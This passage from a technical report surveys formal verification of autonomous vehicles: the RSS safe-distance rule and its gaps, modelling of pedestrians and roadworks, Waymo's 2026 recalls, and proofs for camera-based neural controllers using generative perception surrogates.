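Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, asked whether an automatic tool could check them. They restated the rules for any finite number of cars driving on a straight road without reversing, precisely enough to enter into a theorem prover, and found several problems in the process.

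The most serious problem is out-of-date information. The RSS response time begins when the gap becomes unsafe, and the proof assumes the car knows this immediately. Roohi and colleagues instead let each car observe positions and speeds up to ρ seconds late, and argue informally that the policy then permits collisions. In the running example, observations that are a second old would delay the whole response by a second. The rear car might accelerate for two seconds, reach 29 metres per second and need a gap of 120 metres. If it had kept a gap of only 78 metres, it would hit the front car at about 18 metres per second.

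The obvious repair, counting the observation delay as part of the response time, gives the 120-metre figure directly but works only if the car's acceleration is limited at all times. The policy limits acceleration only while the car's data indicate that the gap is unsafe, so a car with old data may exceed the limit before it detects the danger. Roohi and colleagues were unsure how to fix this and wanted a formal proof of any proposed solution.

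They also objected to the rules for stopped cars. As they read the original policy, a rear car that stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again, and a front car that stopped could never slow down again after setting off. The single-lane rule described above is less strict because it holds back a stopped car only while the gap is unsafe.

Roohi and colleagues then posed five problems for verification tools:

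- Safety: if every car follows the policy, can two cars ever collide?
- Robust safety: does the answer stay the same if the cars' positions differ slightly from those in the model?
- Liveness: can cars actually follow the policy? A rule that nobody can obey prevents every collision among those who obey it.
- Robust liveness: can cars still follow the policy if they deviate slightly from their intended motion?
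- Responsibility: did at least one of the cars in every collision break the rules?

They found no automatic tool that could even express these problems. They compared nine tools, one of them in two versions, and the table below shows how many of these ten entries lacked each feature in 2018. A differential inclusion is like a differential equation, but it gives a range for a rate of change instead of a single value.

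| Missing feature | Where it arises in RSS | Entries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | The safe distance contains squared speeds | 5 of 10 |
| Differential inclusions | The rules set a range of accelerations | 6 of 10 |
| Delays | Cars act on past observations | 10 of 10 |
| Unbounded state | Positions and speeds have no fixed limits | 5 of 10 |
| Unbounded time | The journey has no fixed end | 4 of 10 |
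| Robustness | Small errors should not change the answer | 10 of 10 |

Every entry lacked at least three of the six features, and the tool SpaceEx lacked all of them. One version of another tool, HARE, accepted nonlinear equations of motion but not nonlinear switching conditions, which RSS requires because its switching conditions contain squared speeds. Even if the response time were zero, a tool would still need to support delays, because the policy depends on when the gap first became unsafe and the tool would have to keep track of that time.

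### Which gaps later work has closed

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that also took part in the 2026 tool competition. Their proof covers two cars and closes several of the gaps. It sets no limits on time, position or speed, and it handles the squared speeds. The controller may choose any acceleration within its range at each step. Because the parameters are symbols, the result holds for all positive values that give the front car a higher braking limit than the rear car.

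Like the thermostat proof, this proof relies on an invariant. The invariant is that if the rear car started braking at b₁ and the front car at b₂ at the same moment, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car. If this holds at the start, the RSS rules preserve it from one step to the next.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the RSS distance is the shortest safe one. If the rear car starts even slightly closer, some behaviour within the agreed limits leads to a collision. A gap shorter than 78 metres would therefore require different assumptions. The two also proved similar results for cars that approach each other in the same lane. With the values used here, those cars would need to start 234 metres apart, because each needs its own stopping distance.

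The proof needed human help, so it does not meet the challenge to automatic tools. Hasuo had recommended interactive theorem provers such as KeYmaera X for RSS. The proof also assumes that the rear car has correct values for the current gap and speeds. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for later work, because their forward and backward cases rely on a car stopping before it reverses direction, and a car can reverse its sideways direction without stopping.

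The two automatic tools that proved the 2026 car benchmark with time-varying disturbances can handle nonlinearity and something close to a differential inclusion. However, that benchmark has bounded starting states and a fixed end time.

Work on delays has advanced in more restricted models. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) constructs safety shields, programs that block unsafe actions, for vehicles that receive their observations late. The shield plans for every position a pedestrian could have reached since the last observation, given an assumed walking speed. The method treats driving as a game in which the car must avoid bad states whatever its surroundings do. Such games normally have finitely many states, whereas positions and speeds in RSS vary continuously.

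Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, include a different delay, the time a car takes to switch to a verified fallback controller. In their scenario, a car has to merge between two others, cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a set point. They start from a simple model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model is consistent with the previous one. For the final stop, the model checks two control cycles ahead whether the car could still brake in time. However, the scenario assumes that the three other cars travel at constant speed, whereas the basic RSS rule lets the front car brake at any moment.

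Measurement error remains the hardest gap to close. If the rear car is travelling at 26 metres per second but its speedometer shows 25, it calculates a safe distance of 78 metres when it needs about 86. *ScenicProver* (2025) divides an emergency-braking system into components and proves properties of the system's safety filter in the proof assistant Lean 4. The model assumes that the speed reading is accurate. The distance reading is accurate only under assumptions about the radar and laser sensors, and those assumptions rest on manufacturers' guarantees. None of these works combines all six features from the table in one model.

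### Friction, slopes and brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS in a joint project supported by Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it misses some collisions when the rear car has better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop first. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres during the rear car's response time and by another 4.5 metres before the rear car slows to the front car's speed, so the initial gap must be at least 7.5 metres.

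The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder, so it does not cover this case. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest setting a higher value of b₁ for robotic cars, which brake more effectively than typical human drivers. A manufacturer that follows this advice might not notice that the proof may not apply when its car is behind a heavily loaded lorry. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for these cases and use the larger of the two distances.

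Their wider objection is that the cars' braking limits vary with the slope and the friction between tyres and road. On a 5 per cent descent, gravity reduces each car's braking by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the safe gap in the running example from 78 to 88 metres. Bends also reduce the braking available, because turning uses some of the same grip. At 25 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 250 metres requires 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If a wet road provides 4 m/s² in total, only about 3.1 m/s² remains for braking when the car begins to slow down.

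The two cars may also have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the rear car, slightly to one side, slides on ice. The front car may have better tyres or brakes than the model allows for, and the rear car cannot see them. There is no physical limit of 1 g (9.8 m/s²) on the front car's braking, since the friction coefficient of some materials exceeds 1. The rear car's own brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle.

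Koopman and colleagues calculated how much these differences matter for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a response time of half a second. If the front car can brake at 0.7 to 1 g and the rear car at 0.6 to 1 g, the safe distance is about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the safe distance is 695 metres, or 727 metres if the front car's braking has no upper limit. Passengers would not accept a gap that large on a dry road.

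One proposal is to divide the operational design domain, the full range of conditions a vehicle is designed for, into many small regions. One region might cover flat, dry pavement, and another hills with patches of ice. Each region has its own bounds on braking and its own provably safe distance. The car chooses a region using weather reports, maps and occasional brake tests, and it can switch in advance, for example before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather.

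This keeps gaps short in good conditions, but the proof now depends on the car being in the region it has chosen. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the choice of region as a matter of probability. The proof can also stop applying when the region changes. If rain begins while a car is following at 78 metres, the gap is immediately 30 metres shorter than the wet-road limit. The proof covers the car again only once it has slowed down or dropped back, so the car needs to anticipate the rain.

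*VLM-CASE* (2026) also argues that fixed parameters are either unsafe or too cautious once road conditions change. It uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text, to adapt the car's safety limits to its surroundings. The guarantee then also depends on how well the network recognises a slippery road, which the RSS proof does not cover.

A manufacturer can at least measure its own brakes. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) fits a model of a brake system to test-bench measurements taken at different temperatures, with wet and dry brakes. Six of its parameters stand for effects that the engineers could not derive from physics and had to identify from the data. The model includes friction between the brake pad and the disc, which varies with temperature, wear and dirt. A full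 bound on braking would also have to include the tyres and the road.

### Who chooses the numbers

Regulators have set some limits. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the engineering association's working group on driving assumptions, cites a German regulation under which an automated car may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 raises the gap in the running example to 86 metres. The presentation also cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which counts any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. If the rear car could rely on braking at 5 m/s² itself and assumed 10 m/s² for the front car, it would need a gap of 68 metres.

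Values can also come from measurements of human driving, but *VLM-CASE* cites calibration studies which found that parameters matching average human behaviour may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. The right value also depends on its purpose. Hasuo lists deciding liability as one of the first uses of RSS, and for that purpose an agreed limit is enough, because the rear car is not to blame if the front car brakes harder than the limit. Protecting the rear car's passengers also requires that the front car's braking actually stay within the limit.

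The working group's standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in April 2022. It defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). According to IEEE's working-group page, these assumptions concern the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, so the standard applies directly to how hard the front car might brake. It excludes errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The wet-road crash had a different cause, a wrong value for the rear car's own braking.

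A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on finding and validating values for the assumptions. In May 2026, the group published an amendment that adds scenarios and types of road user (IEEE, 2026). The group's eight active voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia.

Each new scenario also needs its own RSS rule. Hasuo notes that even the single-lane rule required a nontrivial proof, and that the number of driving scenarios is huge. A proved rule stays valid, so the collection can grow over decades. Until it is complete, a car will encounter situations that no rule covers.

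## Describing the road and the people on it

The following-distance rule needs only a few facts about the outside world: the gap, the front car's speed and a limit on how hard that car can brake. Modelling city driving requires many more, and they are harder to get than facts about the car itself. A manufacturer can measure its own brakes on a test bench, but it can't do the same with pedestrians, roadworks or other companies' cars.

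A model of an autonomous vehicle's surroundings is hard to write for three reasons. Nobody can list all the variables that matter. The future values of a listed variable, such as a pedestrian's position, are uncertain. And people react to the vehicle, so their behaviour depends partly on the controller being verified. More data helps mainly with the uncertain values. It does little for variables that nobody thought to record, and data about how people behave around human drivers may not apply to driverless cars.

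### Roadworks, floods and hand signals

An engineer might model a motorway as a set of lanes along which vehicles move within fixed limits on speed and braking. This model is wrong when traffic cones close a lane, because the lane may then contain parked lorries and people on foot, which limits on braking don't describe. The engineer can add a variable for whether a lane is open, but the car then has to work out its value from signs, cones or a police officer's gestures.

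Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had repeated trouble with such closures in 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a freeway lane. Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles, and all its driverless cars had updated software by 29 June.

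The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles also mentions a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the Highway Patrol holds back traffic. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

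These incidents show what a complete model of a freeway would have to include. They are not failures of a proof, since the June filing describes faults in driving software and mentions no formal model. Hand signals were foreseeable, because the California PATH list of competencies includes responding to people who direct traffic after a crash. But defining which arm movements count as hand signals is much harder than including hand signals on a list.

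A specification would need to rank dangers as well as include a variable for closed lanes, because a car may have to choose between a closed lane and an obstacle in an open one. Waymo said that in the May events its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second would be a fault in how the software ranked dangers.

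An engineer who had thought of closures might still have left water on the road out of the model. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow down, but not stop, when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. No verification tool warns about this kind of omission.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

A pedestrian's position is an obvious variable to include, but it is difficult to model. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the edge of a lane 3.5 metres wide and may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk. After t seconds, the pedestrian can be anywhere within a circle of radius 2t metres.

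A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the lane passes 0.85 metres from the kerb, and the circle reaches its path after 0.43 seconds. If the car moves to the far edge of the lane, it passes 1.7 metres from the kerb, and the circle reaches its path after 0.85 seconds. After 1.75 seconds, the circle spans the whole lane.

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car travels 8.5 metres in 0.85 seconds. If the pedestrian is further ahead than that, every plan to drive past in the lane at this speed goes through a place the pedestrian might have reached by then. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would gain only about 0.7 metres, so the car has to be ready to stop.

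No controller can prevent every collision, because the pedestrian may walk into the stationary car. The requirement therefore has to be that the car is not moving when the two touch. Braking from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres, and in that time the pedestrian can walk 5 metres towards the car. The car must therefore start braking about 17.5 metres away, even if it reacts instantly. If it first detects the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, it has no provably safe plan within its lane.

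Once the car has slowed down, it may be able to creep past the pedestrian. If it reacts instantly, it can stop before the pedestrian covers 0.85 metres at speeds up to 1.7 metres per second, which is slower than the pedestrian. If it takes half a second to react, no speed is safe, because the pedestrian can cover a metre before the car starts braking.

For the car to pass at 10 metres per second without slowing, the pedestrian must be further back, about 2.5 metres from the kerb. The car's last chance to stop comes about 16 metres away, 1.6 seconds before it arrives, and the pedestrian can walk a little over 3 metres in that time. Nobody can stand 2.5 metres back on a pavement 2 metres wide, so a car that relied on this model would slow to a crawl or stop for everyone on that pavement.

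A verifier that checked an ordinary driving style against this model would report a counterexample for nearly every pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues expect this outcome even when the engineer knows all the variables. Some of the counterexamples are physically impossible, because the model lets a person reverse direction instantly at full speed. Most describe something a person could do but very rarely does, and the model cannot distinguish these events from likely ones.

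The engineer can restrict the model, for example by assuming that pedestrians leave the pavement only at crossings. The car can then pass at normal speed, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs after a ball. Limiting pedestrians to 2 metres per second is also a restriction, because it leaves out joggers and anyone faster. Somebody running at 5 metres per second gets from the kerb to the car's path in 0.17 seconds. Even with this limit, the model produces constant false alarms about people standing still. A higher limit would cover more people but produce more false alarms.

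A finer model could set different limits for different people, such as a lower one for someone facing away from the road. The car would then have to detect which way people face, and the engineer would have to justify a claim about how such people behave. Each such refinement reduces false alarms but adds variables and assumptions, any of which may be wrong.

### Limits, probabilities and learned models

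The circle around the pedestrian is a nondeterministic model, which limits behaviour but assigns no probabilities. It gives the strongest guarantee available because the guarantee covers everything within those limits. Some limits are unavoidable, however. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) note in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* that no controller can guarantee safety if obstacles can appear directly in front of a moving car.

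Probabilistic models assign probabilities to people's actions instead of setting limits on them. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), describes a household robot whose developers used PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. In the model, the people in the house act at random, with a set probability for each action. PRISM can then calculate how likely an event is, while an ordinary model checker would only determine whether it is possible. This allows the model to include a rare event without requiring the robot to stop whenever that event is possible.

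However, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, the model checker can explore a behaviour only if somebody has put its probability into the model, so unforeseen behaviour is left out, as it is with limits. In another project in the survey, on a pilotless aircraft that collects objects, the researchers obtained the probabilities by running small simulations, so the result also depends on how realistic the simulator was.

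The probabilities of rare events are very hard to measure. Suppose one pedestrian in 100,000 steps into the road without warning. A taxi that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day would encounter this about every 100 days, which is too often to ignore. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than this, an observer would have to watch about 300,000 pedestrians without seeing any of them do it. Even that would give only an average, and the rate probably differs between the street outside a school at closing time and a business district at noon.

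Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) observe in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* that placing cars on a road at random gives unrealistic or physically impossible traffic, because real drivers mostly keep to lanes and make a few distinct types of manoeuvre. They developed Scenic, a programming language for describing realistic random scenes for both simulation and formal verification. In one of their programs, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of the car after 7 to 15 seconds, walks 4 to 7 metres and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds on the way across.

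The program is short and easier to check than a paragraph of English, but it covers a narrow range of behaviour. A pedestrian who hesitates for four seconds is outside the model, and so is one who turns back, unless the program's crossing behaviour includes that. Scenic also draws the three numbers before the run begins, so they cannot depend on how the car approaches.

Learned models of people are based on recordings of their behavior. One technique that Seshia and colleagues discuss is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses what people did to infer a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much those people seem to want them. A pedestrian's formula might weigh the time saved by crossing now against the distance to the nearest car. The engineer can then predict what the pedestrian will do in a new situation by finding the action with the best score.

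The accuracy of such a formula depends on the amount and quality of the data and on the features the designer chose by hand. If the formula has no term for a ball in the road, no amount of data will let it predict that a child may run after the ball. Seshia and colleagues have built models of drivers from experiments with volunteers in a driving simulator, and they consider these models useful for verification. But volunteers may drive differently in a simulator because they can't get hurt.

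A proof that relies on a learned model's prediction of what people will do holds only when that prediction is right. Seshia and colleagues therefore want guarantees about the accuracy of such models, and they want the models to include the uncertainty in what they have learned. One way to include it is to give each probability as a range. If the data suggest that between 1 and 3 pedestrians in 1,000 will cross against the signal, the tool calculates the worst result for any value in that range. This method again sets limits, now on the probabilities, and someone has to justify those as well.

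Only the nondeterministic model can support a proof that nobody will be hit, and in city traffic that proof usually requires the car to crawl. Probabilistic and learned models permit normal driving, but they give an estimate of risk that depends on measurements of human behaviour. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, considered formal methods largely unable to verify human behaviour at the time.

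### What researchers have left out

Many researchers have avoided these difficulties by simplifying the environment. Luckcuck and colleagues found that although people in the field accept the importance of modelling a robot together with its surroundings, the subject had received limited attention. They blame the complexity of the task. Some of the work they reviewed verifies a robot's decisions and ignores the environment. Other work assumes that the surroundings are static and that the robot has a complete description of them before it starts. These assumptions can't hold for a robot that shares its space with people, or for one whose job is to map its surroundings.

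A subtler approach verifies the decision-making software separately from the sensing. The software receives statements such as "the path is clear" from another component, and the proof shows that it always acts correctly on them. This can expose errors in the decision logic. But Farrell and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the sensors and motors work correctly, and Luckcuck and colleagues add that such proofs often still rely on an unstated assumption that the environment is static and known.

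Luckcuck and colleagues describe an exception in which researchers used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from stationary and moving obstacles. The tool carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. A later version by the same researchers allows for imperfect sensors and proves that the robot makes progress, so the robot can't meet the distance requirement by never moving.

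The surveys are from 2018 and 2019, and the tools have improved considerably since then. Some newer studies still give other vehicles very little freedom. The 2026 cruise-control benchmark, for example, limits them to a single constant braking command. Verse's scenarios allow other vehicles more freedom, but they still follow rules that an engineer wrote.

Crude models may be more useful than they look. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used a low-detail simulation to reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs a robot had shown in field tests. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that simple formal models might do similarly well. This is encouraging for finding bugs, but it is weaker evidence for a proof of safety, because the researchers already knew which bugs they were looking for. Reproducing 32 of 33 bugs is very good for a simulation, but a proof whose model left out the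 circumstances of the remaining bug would wrongly imply that the robot was safe.

### When the modelled world makes room

People also respond to what a car does. When a car signals and edges towards the next lane, the driver behind it in that lane usually makes room, and in dense traffic the car may be unable to merge otherwise. A model that allows a wide range of driver behaviour includes this driver, but it also includes one who speeds up to close the gap, so a car that merges only when the merge is proven safe may never merge. If the engineer instead assumes that drivers make room, the car can merge, but a controller that merges without checking for other cars may also pass verification, because the modelled driver always brakes.

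People's habits may also change. If pedestrians learn that driverless taxis always stop for them, they may step out more often, and a model based on last year's recordings would understate the danger.

Selvaraj and colleagues found that an environment model can unintentionally be too favorable to the controller. In their example, a car must stop for stationary obstacles in its lane. In each control cycle, the environment model sets the obstacle's position, the ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either passes on the request or brakes. The model may place the obstacle anywhere that still leaves the car room to brake. This assumption seems fair because it excludes only cases in which no controller could stop the car in time.

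The safety controller in the example is faulty because it checks only whether the car would pass the obstacle within the next cycle at maximum acceleration, not whether the car could stop afterwards. Suppose the car is stationary, the obstacle is 1 metre ahead, a cycle lasts 1 second and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s². At that acceleration the car would travel exactly 1 metre, just reaching the obstacle without passing it, so the controller approves a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It would have to brake at about 16 m/s² to stop in the remaining 0.1 metres, but the car in the model can brake at only 3 m/s².

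A real car would hit the obstacle. But in the model, the environment sets the obstacle's position again at the start of the next cycle, and it must leave the car room to brake. At 3 m/s² the car needs 0.54 metres, so the obstacle has to jump forward by at least 0.44 metres. KeYmaera X's proof that the car never passes the obstacle is correct because, in this model, the obstacle jumps forward whenever the car gets too close.

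The corrected safety controller also checks that the car could still stop after accelerating. If v is the car's speed, T the length of a cycle, A the maximum acceleration and b the braking rate, the distances that the two controllers require are:

- Faulty: vT + ½AT²
- Corrected: vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b

In the example, the corrected controller requires 1.67 metres instead of 1, so it would reject the request and keep the brakes on. Its formula has the same form as the RSS distance, without the term for the front car's movement.

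The proof of the faulty controller used a weak invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, which holds even when the car is 0.1 metres away and certain to crash. Selvaraj and colleagues proved that a stronger condition prevents this error: in every state that the invariant includes, the environment model must allow the obstacle to stay where it is. The invariant that the car can still stop before the obstacle meets this condition. With it, the proof fails for the faulty controller and succeeds for the corrected one. The weak invariant can't distinguish the two controllers, because both proofs succeed with it.

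Checking the assumption while the car was driving would not have been enough, because the alarm would have come only after the car had accelerated. Reactive synthesis, in which software generates a controller from a specification, has the same loophole. The specification typically requires the controller to be safe if the environment respects certain assumptions, so a controller can satisfy it by making those assumptions false. Selvaraj and colleagues cite a 2014 review that concluded no existing method fully solved this problem.

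Their other example has the same faulty safety controller, but the flaw is an extra assumption that the ordinary driving software never requests an acceleration that would take the car further in one cycle than its braking distance. The environment still places every obstacle at least one braking distance away, so the car can't reach an obstacle within a cycle, whatever the safety controller does. KeYmaera X again proves the car safe. It can also prove this with the safety controller removed from the model, so the original proof didn't depend on anything the controller did.

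This assumption prevents a stationary car from ever setting off, because its braking distance is zero, and every journey in the model starts from rest. The assumption looks harmless at normal speeds because, with the numbers above, it excludes no acceleration once the car is travelling faster than about 7 metres per second. Selvaraj and colleagues note that the model passes a common sanity check, which is to prove that at least one run meets the requirement. Their own check is to remove the controller and run the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions alone guarantee the requirement.

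## Describing what the cameras see

Most of the proofs described so far take the positions of objects as given. A real car has to estimate them from sensor data, usually with a neural network when the sensor is a camera. A proof that includes the camera needs a model of the images it may produce in each state.

### Why a camera has no equation

A few lines of equations can describe a car's dynamics because its state and the driver's commands largely determine what happens next. A camera image depends on much more than the car's state. Two pictures taken from the same spot, 20 metres behind a parked van, can differ in the height of the sun, the wetness of the road, the dirt on the lens and the background.

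In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) give the example of requiring that whenever an image shows a car 5 metres ahead, the network reports a car 5 metres ahead. A person understands this immediately, but it is hard to formalise because nobody can write down the set of images it refers to. Listing them is infeasible, since even a picture of 8 by 16 pixels in 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, nearly all of them noise. A verifier needs a rule that separates the images a camera could produce from the rest, and according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method provides one for the real world.

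Equations can describe what a camera sees in a simplified world. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that builds a scene from triangles and uses the geometry of a pinhole camera to calculate the picture from any position. The verifier divides the vehicle's possible positions into regions within which the picture stays exactly the same, and analyses each region separately. The largest scenes had up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour. Later work made the method considerably faster, but a street contains far more detail than 800 edges can represent, and the geometry leaves out fog and glare.

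### A generated runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a neural network that draws pictures. Their example is a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image, a perception network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. A formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ. In each time step Δt, the state changes as follows, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and back wheels:

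- p increases by vΔt sin θ
- θ increases by (v/L)Δt tan φ

Katz and colleagues took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and shrank each to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the recorded ones. The generator takes four numbers as input: p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images of the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

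The generator's output has the same form as the perception network's input, so the two can run as one network. This combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for existing tools to handle. A generator that stands in for the camera is called a perception surrogate. Katz and colleagues divided the range of states into cells and computed, for each cell, every steering angle that the combined network could produce. They then traced which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

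The proof covers every image the generator can produce, which may not include every image the camera can produce. Katz and colleagues tested this by searching the generator's possible outputs for the closest match to each training image. The check is sensible, but it compares the generator only with its own training data, and both could be missing something the camera would see, such as a skid mark further along the runway.

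Cai and colleagues describe the method as changing the specification. The network must now report that a car is 5 metres ahead for every image that a particular generator can produce for that distance. This requirement is precise enough to verify, but they acknowledge that meeting it does not guarantee safety in the real world.

They also found that the original method lost a lot of precision. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the aircraft is 1 to 2 metres from the centreline and the controller halves that offset in the next step, so the aircraft ends up 0.5 to 1 metre away. A tool that first computes the range of corrections, 0.5 to 1 metre, and then combines any correction with any offset gets a range of 0 to 1.5 metres, which is three times as wide as the true range. Cai and colleagues avoid this by adding the equations of motion to the combined network, which keeps each correction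 linked to the offset that caused it. They also chain several time steps into one larger network, a technique called unrolling, so that the tool rounds its results to grid cells less often. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set was 175 per cent larger than theirs.

### Braking for a stationary obstacle

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle, d, and the car's speed, v. Every 0.05 seconds, they change as follows:

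- d decreases by 0.05v
- v decreases by 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The braking command u ranges from 0, where the car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking, to 1, where it slows at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. A front camera produces 32-by-32-pixel images, which a perception network uses to estimate the distance. The controller receives this estimate and the car's exact speed.

The car starts up to 60 metres from the obstacle at up to 30 metres per second. A grid divides these starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For each cell, the tool must show that the car stops in time for every image the surrogate can produce. With grey images, Cai and colleagues' method found neither a proof nor a failure for 38 per cent of the cells.

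Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, classified every cell as safe or unsafe. Their procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell and marks the cell unsafe if any run ends in a collision. For the remaining cells, it computes the reachable set forward in time and splits a cell into smaller pieces if the set is too loose. It also works backwards from the collision to find all the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the remaining time, then checks whether the forward set avoids them. This backward analysis decided 3,774 of the 6,536 cells that the procedure proved safe. Unrolling decided only three, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why.

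| Images and method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The 2026 runs used the Nvidia H100, a chip for data centres. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to the cells that the earlier method had left unresolved.

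The number of unsafe cells is a poor measure of the controller. At 20 metres per second, a car needs about 25 metres to stop under full braking, so one that starts 20 metres from the obstacle will hit it whatever the controller does. States like this, where a crash is unavoidable, make up nearly a third of the grid and most of the unsafe cells.

The complete result for grey images is impressive as a computation, but the surrogate behind it is poor. Akinwande and colleagues compared the surrogate's images with simulator images using a measure of structural similarity, and it scored 0.449, where identical images score 1. They found that it reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses the structure. The images that Cai and colleagues trained it on are not public, so part of the mismatch may come from differences between the simulated scenes. None of the surrogate's four latent variables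 has a physical meaning, so nobody can say which weather or lighting the proof covers.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues built a different surrogate, called a world model, which learns to generate what a sensor would record. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained it on images from simulated drives through one town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The world model scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour GAN, and has less than a hundredth as many parameters. Using it, they resolved over 80 per cent of the cells. Nearly all the remaining cells were still unanalysed, and they estimated that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

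This proof covers any height of the sun, which is a condition that a person can understand. But the sun's height is the surrogate's only source of variation, so the model doesn't cover a wet road or an obstacle of a different colour. The model also lets the sun jump from the horizon to directly overhead between two images. Like letting the pedestrian reverse direction instantly, this keeps the proof sound but makes it harder to complete.

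The colour result also relies on an easier perception network than the original benchmark's, which uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They then measured how many cells they could verify in 10 GPU-hours with each of three networks:

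| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original attention network | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.17 m |

The original network measures distance more than twice as accurately as the other two, but each cell takes about 12 times as much work to verify as with the convolutional network. A manufacturer that chose a network because it was easy to verify could therefore end up with a car that measures distance less accurately. All three networks are tiny by current standards. Mitra and colleagues note that perception networks can have billions of parameters.

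Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee links the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They measured the similarity between the two on sample images from a simulator. They don't claim that the proof accounts for every rounding error in the software that computes the bounds.

### What two more variables would cost

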